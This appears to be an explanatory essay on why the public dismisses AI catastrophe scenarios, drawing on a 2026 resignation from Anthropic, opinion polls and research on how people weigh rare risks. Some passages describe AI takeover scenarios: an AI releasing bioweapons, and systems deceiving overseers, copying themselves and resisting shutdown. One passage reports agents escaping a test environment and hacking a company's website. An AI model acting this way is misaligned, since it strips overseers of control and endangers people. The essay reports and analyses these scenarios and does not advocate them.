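# Why the public often dismisses AI catastrophe scenarios, and whether it should

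## What is being dismissed, and three ways of dismissing it

An AI catastrophe scenario describes how artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, permanent loss of human control or a breakdown of society. Philosophers and computer scientists have published such scenarios for years, and some heads of leading AI companies now treat them as real possibilities. Most of the public does not act on them. In polls, many people agree that AI could destroy humanity, yet few name AI among the issues that matter most to them. Dismissal here therefore means treating a catastrophe scenario as not worth attention or action, whether or not one believes it could happen. People come to dismiss these scenarios in quite different ways.

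On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years doing research there and at its rival OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building the technology believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, a report for the Associated Press.

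Evan Hubinger, a more senior colleague, backed him the same night. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his reply: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported a qualification that many retellings dropped: he considered the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about how fast the technology might advance and improve itself. GDN Online pointed out that he did not explain how AI would kill everyone.

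Twelve days after Coxon's post, the writer Craig Oliver (2026), in *If AI could destroy us, why aren’t we screaming?*, described Londoners carrying on as usual, with passengers reading books and watching cat videos. The trainers at his gym brought up the end of the world without prompting, decided within half a minute that it would not happen, and told him to work on his shoulder presses. This is one man's impression of one city, and it cannot show how many people were privately alarmed. It does illustrate the puzzle, since even Oliver, who said he had little choice but to believe the experts, carried on with his workout.

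### The range of scenarios

"Doom", the usual word in these debates, has no settled meaning. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people use it to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The article also distinguishes disasters in which people use very powerful AI as a weapon from those in which they lose control of the AI.

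In an extinction scenario, nobody survives. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, the blogger Alex Wennerberg (2026) quotes a detailed example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this scenario, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed through major cities. Once they have infected almost everyone, the AI triggers them with a chemical spray, and drones then hunt down the few people still alive in bunkers and submarines.

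Permanent loss of human control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems on which their world depends, whether or not anyone dies. These systems might deceive their overseers, copy themselves and resist being shut down. The version that Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls the nightmare scenario begins with recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI faster than people can follow. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, wrote that he expects people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, and that most people "could die" in that case.

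Large upheaval is the least exotic of the three. A cyberattack could cripple power or water supplies, or AI could take over so much work that mass unemployment follows. Upheaval counts as a catastrophe only if society breaks down under the strain. A deep slump would be serious, but it wouldn't count if the courts still worked and the shops still had food.

A reason to dismiss one of these may not apply to another. Someone who finds it absurd that software would turn on its makers has a reason to doubt that an AI would seize control, but not that a terrorist could use AI to design a pathogen, since the terrorist already intends harm. Someone who doubts that any attack could reach every bunker and submarine has a fair objection to the last step of the AI Futures Project's story, but can still expect an attack to kill most of humanity.

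Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, shows how easily someone can dismiss different predictions about AI together. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that he called the prediction that AI will destroy half of American jobs "complete nonsense" and that he also rejects the idea that it will destroy the world. The article adds that he has a vested interest in a hopeful picture. He may be right about both, but he needs a separate argument for each, because how labour markets adapt to new machines has no bearing on whether someone can build a plague.

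The same care applies to probabilities. Extinction is one kind of catastrophe among several, so its probability can never exceed the probability of catastrophe in general:

P(extinction) ≤ P(extinction or permanent loss of control) ≤ P(any catastrophe)

A person can therefore consistently think extinction very unlikely and a breakdown of society fairly likely. Published estimates are hard to compare for the same reason. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for the death of all humans within ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 25% to things going "really, really badly", which could mean something much less severe. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave "maybe 20%" to misaligned AI stopping people from living normally in a single year, whether through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war. His estimate covers a much shorter period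 than Hubinger's but a much wider range of outcomes. Reports can also disagree about what an estimate covers. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, has given odds of 10% to 20%. Axios reports these as the odds of extinction, while Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports them as the odds of "AI-driven catastrophe".

### Three forms of dismissal

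Three people on Oliver's train might look equally calm for different reasons. One thinks the catastrophe will not happen. Another thinks it might, but that other things matter more. The third is quite worried but sees nothing he can do about it.

"It will not happen" is a belief that evidence can support or count against. The science writer Philip Ball defends a considered version in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He argues that the AI industry imposed the story of AI as humanity's destroyer, and that journalists covering Coxon and Hubinger hardly asked where their claims came from because they assumed that the people who make a technology must know it best. Oliver's trainers reached the same conclusion faster, reasoning that there is always a scare. Ball's argument and the trainers' rule of thumb deserve very different amounts of respect, but both concern what is true, not how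 busy or powerless people are.

"Other things matter more" is a ranking of concerns, so people can hold this view even if they find the catastrophe scenarios quite believable. The subtitle of Robbins (2026), *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, is "Most people have bigger problems." A second version ranks AI's present harms above its imagined ones. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, combines two forms of dismissal by calling the scenarios both fantasies and a distraction. Wennerberg reports that the technology critic Paris Marx similarly calls the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that advertises the companies' products and plays down the more ordinary damage.

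One way to test a ranking is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of a £50 prize has an expected value of 50p. In a world of about 8 billion people, a 10% chance that everyone dies comes to 800 million expected deaths. Someone who thinks Hubinger is a hundred times too pessimistic, and puts the chance at 0.1%, still gets 8 million. Extinction therefore ranks high by expected value even after a very large discount for exaggeration. Few people rank their worries this way, though, and whether they should is a separate dispute.

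People's top concerns depend heavily on salience, which is how readily an issue comes to mind and how highly people rank it against others. After a burglary next door, a family thinks about locks for weeks, though its own risk may have barely changed. Coxon's post illustrates this because it repeated a warning that better-known people had already given. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly 1 million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference largely to timing, since by September much of the American public had turned against the industry over its data centres. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, adds that OpenAI's agents had recently escaped a test environment and hacked the website of another company, Hugging Face, which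 gave readers something concrete to picture.

Part of the effect may also have reinforced itself. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call it an "availability cascade" when a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. As Lichtenberg points out, this can happen to true claims as easily as to false ones. Coxon's large audience and Sharma's small one are therefore no evidence of whether either was right.

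Someone who says "There is nothing I can do" may fully believe the scenario and rank AI above every other concern. The person lacks efficacy, the belief that an action would work and that one is able to take it. A smoker who trusts nicotine patches but doubts that she would keep wearing them has the first part of that belief but not the second. Forlini writes that a friend who covers arts and culture asked in their group chat what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". Coxon's post didn't answer that question. He mainly urged other researchers at AI companies to call for different conditions, and he proposed no law and named no project that anyone could shut down. Some people online suggested calling one's legislators, but a reader might reasonably wonder what one call would change.

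That doubt points to a collective action problem, in which everyone gains if many people act, but each person gains almost nothing from acting alone. If a million calls to legislators would slow a dangerous project and one call would do nothing, each person can be right that her own call is futile, yet everyone is worse off if nobody calls. The companies face a similar problem. Axios describes their choice as slowing down and falling behind, or pressing ahead and perhaps losing control.

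People dismiss these scenarios for different reasons, so an answer to one form of dismissal may not address the others. Better evidence that AI could kill everyone should sway someone who thinks it won't happen, but it doesn't help someone who feels helpless, and perhaps only worries them more.

### Three questions

Arguments about dismissal also tend to mix three questions: what to believe, where a person should direct her attention, and what a society should prepare for. The first is about probabilities. The second depends on what else is going on in someone's life and on whether her worrying would achieve anything. A nurse with two children and a sick parent might accept Hubinger's estimate and still be right to spend her evening on something else. The third is different because a government can pay some people to think about AI full time while everyone else gets on with their lives.

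Wennerberg shifts between the first two. He writes that if he believed humanity had a 10% to 50% chance of extinction next year, he would be out of his mind, and he finds it strange that safety researchers discuss the prospect so clinically. He accepts that they are sincere, and wonders why they struggle so much to convince others of it. That fairly describes how they come across. But panic is a poor measure of belief, because people vary in temperament, and someone who has lived with a bad prognosis for years may talk about it calmly. So calm does not prove that either researchers or London commuters disbelieve the warnings.

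Using AI is no better as a test. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports polling by the research group Epoch AI and the firm Ipsos, which found that the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. The figures end before Coxon resigned, so they cannot show how anyone responded to him. Even later figures would settle little, because Hubinger's worry was about models that do not exist yet, and a person can share it and still use today's chatbots.

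A comparison from Axios helps separate the questions. In it, Boeing's head of safety tells passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company does not know how to make it safe. A passenger might believe this and stay in her seat, because her plane belongs to the current generation. She would also expect a regulator to ground the next one.

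Oliver's example is the Millennium Bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 arrived because programmers had not allowed for the change of date. He reported on it for two years. Very little broke, and many people remember it as a false alarm. Oliver attributes this to the thousands of people who had spent two years correcting dates. Someone in 1998 who expected no disaster was right and had no need to worry, but a bank that cancelled its repairs because of that forecast would have made a serious error, since the forecast depended on banks doing the repairs.

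## What polls show about belief and priority

Disbelief is the easiest of the three forms of dismissal to measure, because pollsters can ask about it directly. It is a minority view in the United States. Three national polls from 2025 and 2026 used different questions about whether AI threatens humanity, and in each, more people took the danger seriously than did not.

### How many people believe it

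YouGov (2025), a poll conducted for Yahoo between October 23 and 27, 2025, asked 1,770 American adults how likely each of five predictions about AI was to come true "at some point in the future". The last was "AI will destroy humanity", which 20% thought very likely and 34% somewhat likely (53% combined, after rounding), while 47% thought it unlikely. The poll did not offer "not sure" as an answer, so people without a view had to choose likely or unlikely.

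Politico's poll came days after Coxon and Hubinger's warnings. The London firm Public First ran it online between September 13 and 15, 2026, and asked 2,064 adults how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, for a total of 63%. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency, reports that 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none. The others had no answer.

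Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on September 30, measured concern instead of likelihood. In the poll, 73% were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

Even fewer people reject the possibility outright. In the Yahoo poll, 14% thought the destruction of humanity "not likely at all", and 7% of Politico's respondents saw no risk. In Quinnipiac's poll, 11% were not concerned at all, though a person can be unconcerned about something they think possible.

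People hold these beliefs despite having little trust in the companies that issue the warnings. Quinnipiac University found that 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Politico's poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, which is roughly Paris Marx's view. Far fewer people hold that view than share the fear.

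It is less clear what people picture when they say they are concerned. When asked to choose, 52% of Quinnipiac University's respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. So the 73% cannot all be imagining the loss of control that Hubinger and Christiano describe, and many may have a terrorist or a hostile government in mind. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own initiative.

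Unfamiliarity with the technology does not explain the fear either. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) similarly found that 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, as did half of all Americans. Many heavy users have these fears even though, as a group, they tend to be more hopeful about AI in general. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, found that 29% of heavy users expected AI to be bad for the country over the next ten years, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month.

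### Where AI ranks

Far fewer people treat AI as a priority than think it is likely to cause human extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Twenty-five percent thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

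The poll shows that AI was a leading concern for very few voters in early June, even among those who expected it to end in extinction. The words "don't care" in the title overstate this result, because the poll counts a voter who ranks AI third, behind rent and hospital bills, the same as one who never thinks about AI.

That was three months before Coxon resigned, and AI's share may have grown since, but not enough to reach the top. In October, YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reported that inflation, which had led the list for four years, was the top issue for more people than ever. Later that month, Associated Press' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026) found that voters of both parties agreed on those two priorities.

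The people who told YouGov a year earlier that AI would probably destroy humanity were already worried about the cost of living. In that survey, 71% were concerned about being able to afford groceries, 38% of them "very concerned", the strongest answer available. The AI question didn't specify a date, whereas people have to pay for groceries every week.

### How much of the gap comes from the questions

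Politico and The Argument polled different people, with different questions, more than three months apart, so comparing Politico's 63% with The Argument's 6% doesn't show that nine in ten of the people who see the danger ignore it.

Someone who puts the chance that AI ever destroys humanity at 10%, close to Hubinger's figure, would count as a sceptic in two of the polls and a believer in the other two. Because an outcome with a 10% chance is unlikely, YouGov would have counted her among the 47%, and The Argument would have left her out of its 27%. But in Politico's poll she would probably have called the risk moderate or significant, and Quinnipiac would surely have recorded her as concerned.

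This is why the three figures shouldn't be read as a trend. In date order they are 53%, 27% and 63%, which would mean that belief halved by early summer and then more than doubled by mid-September. The September warnings may well have raised the last figure, but we can't tell by how much because the question changed. The Argument also polled registered voters, while the other two polled all adults, and it asked about extinction, which is narrower than the destruction of humanity.

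Adding a condition to a question can also change the answers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a survey in the same month as the Yahoo poll. Half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards", while only 20% of the Yahoo respondents thought the destruction of humanity very likely. Significant harm includes much more than destruction, and people who expect proper safeguards can still agree with the conditional statement.

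Another problem is that a respondent who calls the end of humanity "somewhat likely" does not have to give anything up, defend the answer or even remember it the next day. Some odd results in the Yahoo poll suggest that some respondents gave their answers lightly. While 53% thought that AI would probably destroy humanity, only 47% expected its effect on humanity to be mostly negative, so at least 6% must have given the first answer and not the second. In the same poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could not control it. These add up to 124%, so at least 24% must have called both likely, though the two are hard to reconcile.

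In YouGov's 2023 survey on nine possible causes of human extinction, 44% of respondents said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 62% for an act of God and 25% for an alien invasion. Presumably few of that 25% have prepared for an invasion. Apparently, a quarter of the public will call almost any catastrophe somewhat likely when a survey suggests it, though it would be wrong to infer that nobody means what they tell pollsters about AI.

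Support for AI safety measures is less lopsided when poll questions mention a downside. Quinnipiac University found that 86% would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, a downside mainly for the companies. Politico asked about a downside for the country, and Sputnik reports that 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries for safer systems, while 37% would take the safety risk to keep the lead.

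The way pollsters ask about priority, by contrast, makes AI look less important. The belief questions all name the danger and ask for a reaction. An unprompted question, such as "What is the most important problem facing the country?", leaves people to raise AI themselves, which someone who has not thought about it for a month won't do.

Poll results also depend on how many answers respondents can give. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 adults conducted from September 24 to 28 by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. About eight in ten thought that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority in the government's approach to AI. Respondents could give that rating to as many goals as they liked, whereas The Argument's voters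 could choose only two issues. If everyone picks two issues from a list of 20, the average issue gets 10%, so 6% is low but not extraordinary.

Even nuclear war gets a lower share when respondents can choose only a few threats. In 2023, 70% told YouGov that nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which let 1,128 adult citizens choose up to three most likely causes of extinction, 55% chose nuclear war and 26% a pandemic. The surveys were two years apart, so the limit may not explain the whole difference.

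Measurement cannot fully explain the gap between belief and priority, though, because The Argument asked the same voters both questions in the same week. In its poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so but left AI out of their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who included it, or roughly 7% of the believers. The other 4 points of AI's 6% total came from the 73% who did not call extinction likely, or between 5% and 6% of that group. Both rates are approximate because of rounding. If a short list were the only obstacle, believers should have chosen AI much more often than other voters, but the two rates were close. About two thirds of the voters who ranked AI highly did not think extinction likely, so they must have had some other reason.

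### What has changed since 2023

Pollsters have to ask the same question more than once to find a trend. According to Our World in Data, a site that charts long-run statistics, comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI is rare, and most surveys cover only one point in time.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would cause the end of humanity. YouGov has repeated the question, and by 2026 the figure had risen to 61% for liberals but was 44% for conservatives. Concern seems to have dipped before it rose. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults in which 36% were concerned, a smaller share than in either group in 2023.

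Attitudes to AI in general have become more negative recently. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI after two years of growing more positive. Rutgers found that the share who feel angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in the week of the September warnings.

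In September 2026, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. The warnings from Anthropic's staff came between the two polls. They did not noticeably change what people expect from AI in their own lives, though they may have changed what people think about human survival.

### The party split

In 2023 conservatives were slightly more worried about extinction than liberals, but by 2026 liberals were more worried by 17 points. The apparent size of the gap depends on the question, as these 2026 results show.

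| Poll | Answer | More liberal group | More conservative group |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives |
| The Express Tribune, on Politico's poll | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters |
| Labow, on AP-NORC's poll | AI is developing too quickly | 76% of Democrats | 54% of Republicans |

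Democrats and Republicans disagree much more about how serious and urgent the danger from AI is than about whether it exists. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Yet most Trump voters see at least a moderate risk to humanity, although Trump has played down such fears. Labow also reports that similar shares of both parties want the government to prioritise human control of AI.

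Politics probably explains part of the shift. Rutgers found that in late 2024 Democrats were more confident than Republicans that AI would act in the public interest, by 56% to 45%. Trump then returned to office and made AI development a national priority, which gave his opponents a new reason to distrust it. Both sides saw the same advances in AI, so those alone cannot explain why only liberals became more worried. But the two sides might have interpreted the evidence differently, and the people who call themselves liberal in 2026 are not exactly the people who did so in 2023. These explanations also don't show which side has judged the danger better.

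### Jobs and data centres

Some AI issues have quickly come to matter more to the public, and they involve harms that people can see or easily imagine in their own town. The clearest evidence comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. Because 1,241 people took part both times, the researchers could track how individuals' views changed.

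Opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61% in those four months, and strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. Overall opposition grew in both parties, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Views of AI itself did not measurably worsen over the same period. The share who expected it to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

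Many Americans oppose AI data centres for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports that 65% opposed one in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. It calls data centre construction one of the most potent AI-related battles of the midterm elections. In AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025), 72% were at least somewhat concerned about AI's effect on the environment, and PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that this concern had increased a year later.

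Fear for jobs has also risen. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70% expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that concern has kept rising among young adults, who worry particularly about job loss. But much of this fear is for other people. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people in early 2026 whether they worried about losing their own job or hours to AI, 29% did, 41% did not, and 30% were not working.

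A widespread worry doesn't automatically become a priority. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports an April Fox News poll in which more voters thought AI hurts privacy (63%) than thought it hurts job creation (56%). Yet data centres have become the election fight. Unlike these broader worries, a data centre is a particular building that residents can try to stop, so visibility may not be the only reason for the fight.

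Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that AI's dangers stay theoretical for voters who do not see its impact in their own lives. Their poll offers some support. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain compares this with abortion. Before Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, was overturned, polls gave little warning of how badly its end would hurt Republicans in 2022.

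Yank-Jacobs worries that AI will become a leading issue only after a crisis. That might be bearable if the crisis is unemployment, since job losses can mount over months while voters and governments respond. But in an extinction scenario like the AI Futures Project's, almost everyone is already infected by the time the first harm is visible.

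## How people weigh rare and severe outcomes

A family on a flood plain has to decide whether to buy insurance before a flood comes. Anyone who hears a warning about AI is in a similar position, since waiting for visible harm may mean waiting too long. Psychologists and economists have studied decisions like the family's for about fifty years, and have found that some people worry far too much about rare disasters while others ignore them altogether.

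### What a stated probability counts for

Suppose a house has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a flood that would cost its owner $200,000. The expected cost is 0.001 × $200,000, or $200 a year. An owner who went purely by expected value would pay up to $200 a year for full insurance. Most owners have good reason to pay somewhat more, because a sudden loss of $200,000 could ruin them and a yearly bill of $250 would not. Turning down a policy at $150 is harder to explain if the owner can afford it.

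Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured how people's choices depart from expected value. They asked 25 graduate students to choose repeatedly between a gamble and a sure amount, to find the sure amount each student treated as equal to the gamble. A 1% chance of losing $400 has an expected loss of $4, but the median student would have accepted a sure loss of $14 to avoid it. A 50% chance of losing $200 has an expected loss of $100, but the median student would have accepted a sure loss of only $89 to avoid it. This pattern, in which people give a stated probability more or less weight than its actual size, is called probability weighting.

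They summarised the pattern in a formula:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is its weight in the choice, and g sets how much the two differ. If g is 1, the weight equals the probability. The median student's g for losses was 0.69. For a probability of 0.001, p^g is about 0.0085, the bracket comes to 1.0078, and raising that to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.0114. Dividing 0.0085 by 1.0114 gives a weight of about 0.0084.

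| Stated probability of a loss | Weight in the choice | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0084 | 8.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.040 | 4.0 |
| 0.10 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.9 |

The owner on the flood plain would therefore treat a 1 in 1,000 chance as if it were about 1 in 120. Tversky and Kahneman also found that the felt size of a loss grows roughly as the amount to the power 0.88, so a loss twice as large does not feel quite twice as bad. With both effects included, the owner would pay up to about $880 a year, more than four times the expected cost.

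If the same formula held for extinction, people would give a described risk more weight than its probability warrants. They would treat a 10% chance, which is close to Hubinger's figure, as if it were 17%. Someone who put the chance at 0.1%, a hundred times lower, would still give it a twentieth of the weight given by someone who accepted the 10% figure, rather than a hundredth.

The basic pattern has held up elsewhere. Goyal and Miyapuram gave much the same gambles to 24 university students in India (*Feedback Influences Discriminability and Attractiveness Components of Probability Weighting in Descriptive Choice*, 2019). When the chance of a loss was 25% or less, the students made risk-seeking choices only 24% of the time.

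People also tend to overestimate how common rare dangers are. This is an error of belief, separate from how they weigh outcomes. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, found that people overestimate the frequency of rare causes of death and underestimate that of common ones. They overestimate dramatic causes the most. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, report that people wrongly believed that homicide killed more people than diabetes or stomach cancer. People also thought that accidents killed as many people as diseases, although diseases killed about 15 times as many.

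In at least one case involving AI, people put a rare and vivid danger first. Some ethicists and engineers think that asking whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger or a pedestrian is a distraction, because the situation will hardly ever arise. Gill (2021), in *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, asked 1,006 American adults and 672 students to rate the importance of this dilemma and of more ordinary problems, such as bad weather, misread road signs and legal liability. Both groups rated the dilemma as significantly more important than any of the others. They may have cared more about the principle than the odds, so this isn't a clean test of how people weigh probabilities. But it does show that the public can take a far-fetched AI scenario seriously, at least once a researcher has described it to them.

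The figure of 0.0084 needs caution because the top row of the table extends the curve well past the data. Tversky and Kahneman tested no probability between zero and 1%, and they claimed a reasonably good fit only from 5% to 95%. The 10% row is well supported because it falls within that range. *Rediscovering Risk*, a commentary on this research, warns that "near zero and one, all bets are off". *Kahneman’s Insights for Climate Risks* (Botzen, Thepaut and Banerjee, 2025) says that Kahneman and Tversky recognised this problem, and that people may give too much or too little weight to a flood or a storm depending on the context.

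### The threshold of concern

Many people seem to treat a risk as zero when its probability falls below some threshold, however bad the outcome. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1977) proposed this "threshold of concern" after a series of insurance experiments with imaginary urns.

Each urn held 1,000 balls, some blue and the rest red. A player who drew a blue ball lost points unless they had bought insurance for one point. One urn had a single blue ball, which carried a loss of 1,000 points. Another had 250 blue balls, each carrying a loss of 4 points. The expected loss was one point for every urn, the same as the premium, so a player who went by expected value would not have cared which urns to insure. By Tversky and Kahneman's later estimates, the risk from the urn with one blue ball should have felt nearly four times as bad as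 paying the premium, and the risk from the urn with 250 about as bad as paying it. Players instead preferred to insure against the likely small losses and tended not to insure against the rare large one.

A threshold would explain this, but so would the way people feel about large losses. If losing 1,000 points feels much less than a thousand times as bad as losing one, a player may prefer a tiny chance of the big loss to the sure loss of the premium. Kunreuther and Slovic (1977), in *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior*, add that many people treated insurance as an investment. They liked policies that paid out often and saw a premium for a disaster that never came as money wasted.

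Kunreuther and Slovic describe interviews with 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone parts of the United States and 1,006 in earthquake-prone parts of California, about half of whom had insurance. Many knew nothing about the policies on offer or had little idea how likely a disaster was. Few people bought flood insurance, even though the government had subsidised it heavily. Hopes of a government rescue can't fully explain this, because a large number of the uninsured expected no federal aid. Both the homeowners and the players in the laboratory experiments said they had little wish to worry about unlikely hazards. Kunreuther and Slovic found this understandable, because people have a "finite reservoir of concern" and nobody could live a productive life while attending to every remote threat.

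Later experiments have cast doubt on the urn result. In *To Insure or not to Insure*, Theil gave 118 students in Vienna choices with the same probabilities. The losses were in money instead of points, and the chances were given as losses per thousand instead of balls in an urn. The table shows how many students preferred insurance when the premium equalled the expected loss.

| Chance of loss | Points at stake, Slovic and colleagues | Money at stake, Theil | Theil's students who preferred insurance |
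|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 59.8% |
| 0.005 | 200 | 20,000 | 59.0% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | 57.3% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 2,000 | 41.9% |
| 0.10 | 10 | 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 400 | 28.2% |

These students were most willing to insure against the rarest and largest loss. Theil concluded that the original preference was an artefact of an odd design. *Insurance Decisions for Low-Probability Losses*, by Laury, McInnes and Swarthout, also found that people bought more insurance against less likely losses when the expected loss stayed the same. So it would be wrong to claim that people in general prefer to ignore rare disasters. But even in Vienna, about 40% of the students turned down a fair premium against a 1 in 1,000 chance of the largest loss, and we can't tell from the average whether they weighed the risk and accepted it or treated it as zero.

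Researchers can identify people who use a threshold by asking them. Botzen, Duijndam and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral biases and heuristics in perceptions of COVID‐19 risks and prevention decisions*, surveyed 3,600 Dutch homeowners in June and July 2020, after the first wave of the pandemic. They asked whether people agreed that the probability of catching the virus was so low that they were not concerned about its consequences for their health. About one in four agreed at least partly. The researchers adapted the question from flood studies by Peter Robinson and Wouter Botzen, and report that people likewise tend not to want to protect themselves against a flood they consider very unlikely.

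Those who agreed more strongly with the statement were less likely to wash their hands as advised, keep their distance, stay at home or refuse visitors. They were also less supportive of lockdowns. They expected to be less ill if they caught the virus, although the severity of an illness has no logical connection with the chance of catching it. Botzen and colleagues take this as a sign that people who round a probability down to zero also stop thinking about the consequences. The influence could also run the other way, since a healthy person who expects a mild illness has less reason to be concerned at any probability. The survey was done at a single point in time, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. But relying on the threshold would have misled many people, because 45% of respondents put their chance of infection over the next year at 1 in 1,000 or less, when about 5% of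 the Dutch population had already caught the virus.

Ignoring risks below a threshold can be rational. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest that people want to maximise expected utility, which is expected value with each outcome weighted by how much it matters to the person, but that finding out the true probability of a rare event takes time and effort. If the owner on the flood plain could insure against an expected loss of $200 for $150, her expected saving would be $50, and she might reasonably not spend a weekend studying river levels to find that out. A person who hears that AI might kill everyone faces a far harder research task, because experts disagree and the argument is about machines that don't exist yet. If she doubts that the answer would change anything she does, she may never start. She would then be dismissing the scenario because she guessed that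 it wasn't worth her time to investigate, without having judged it false.

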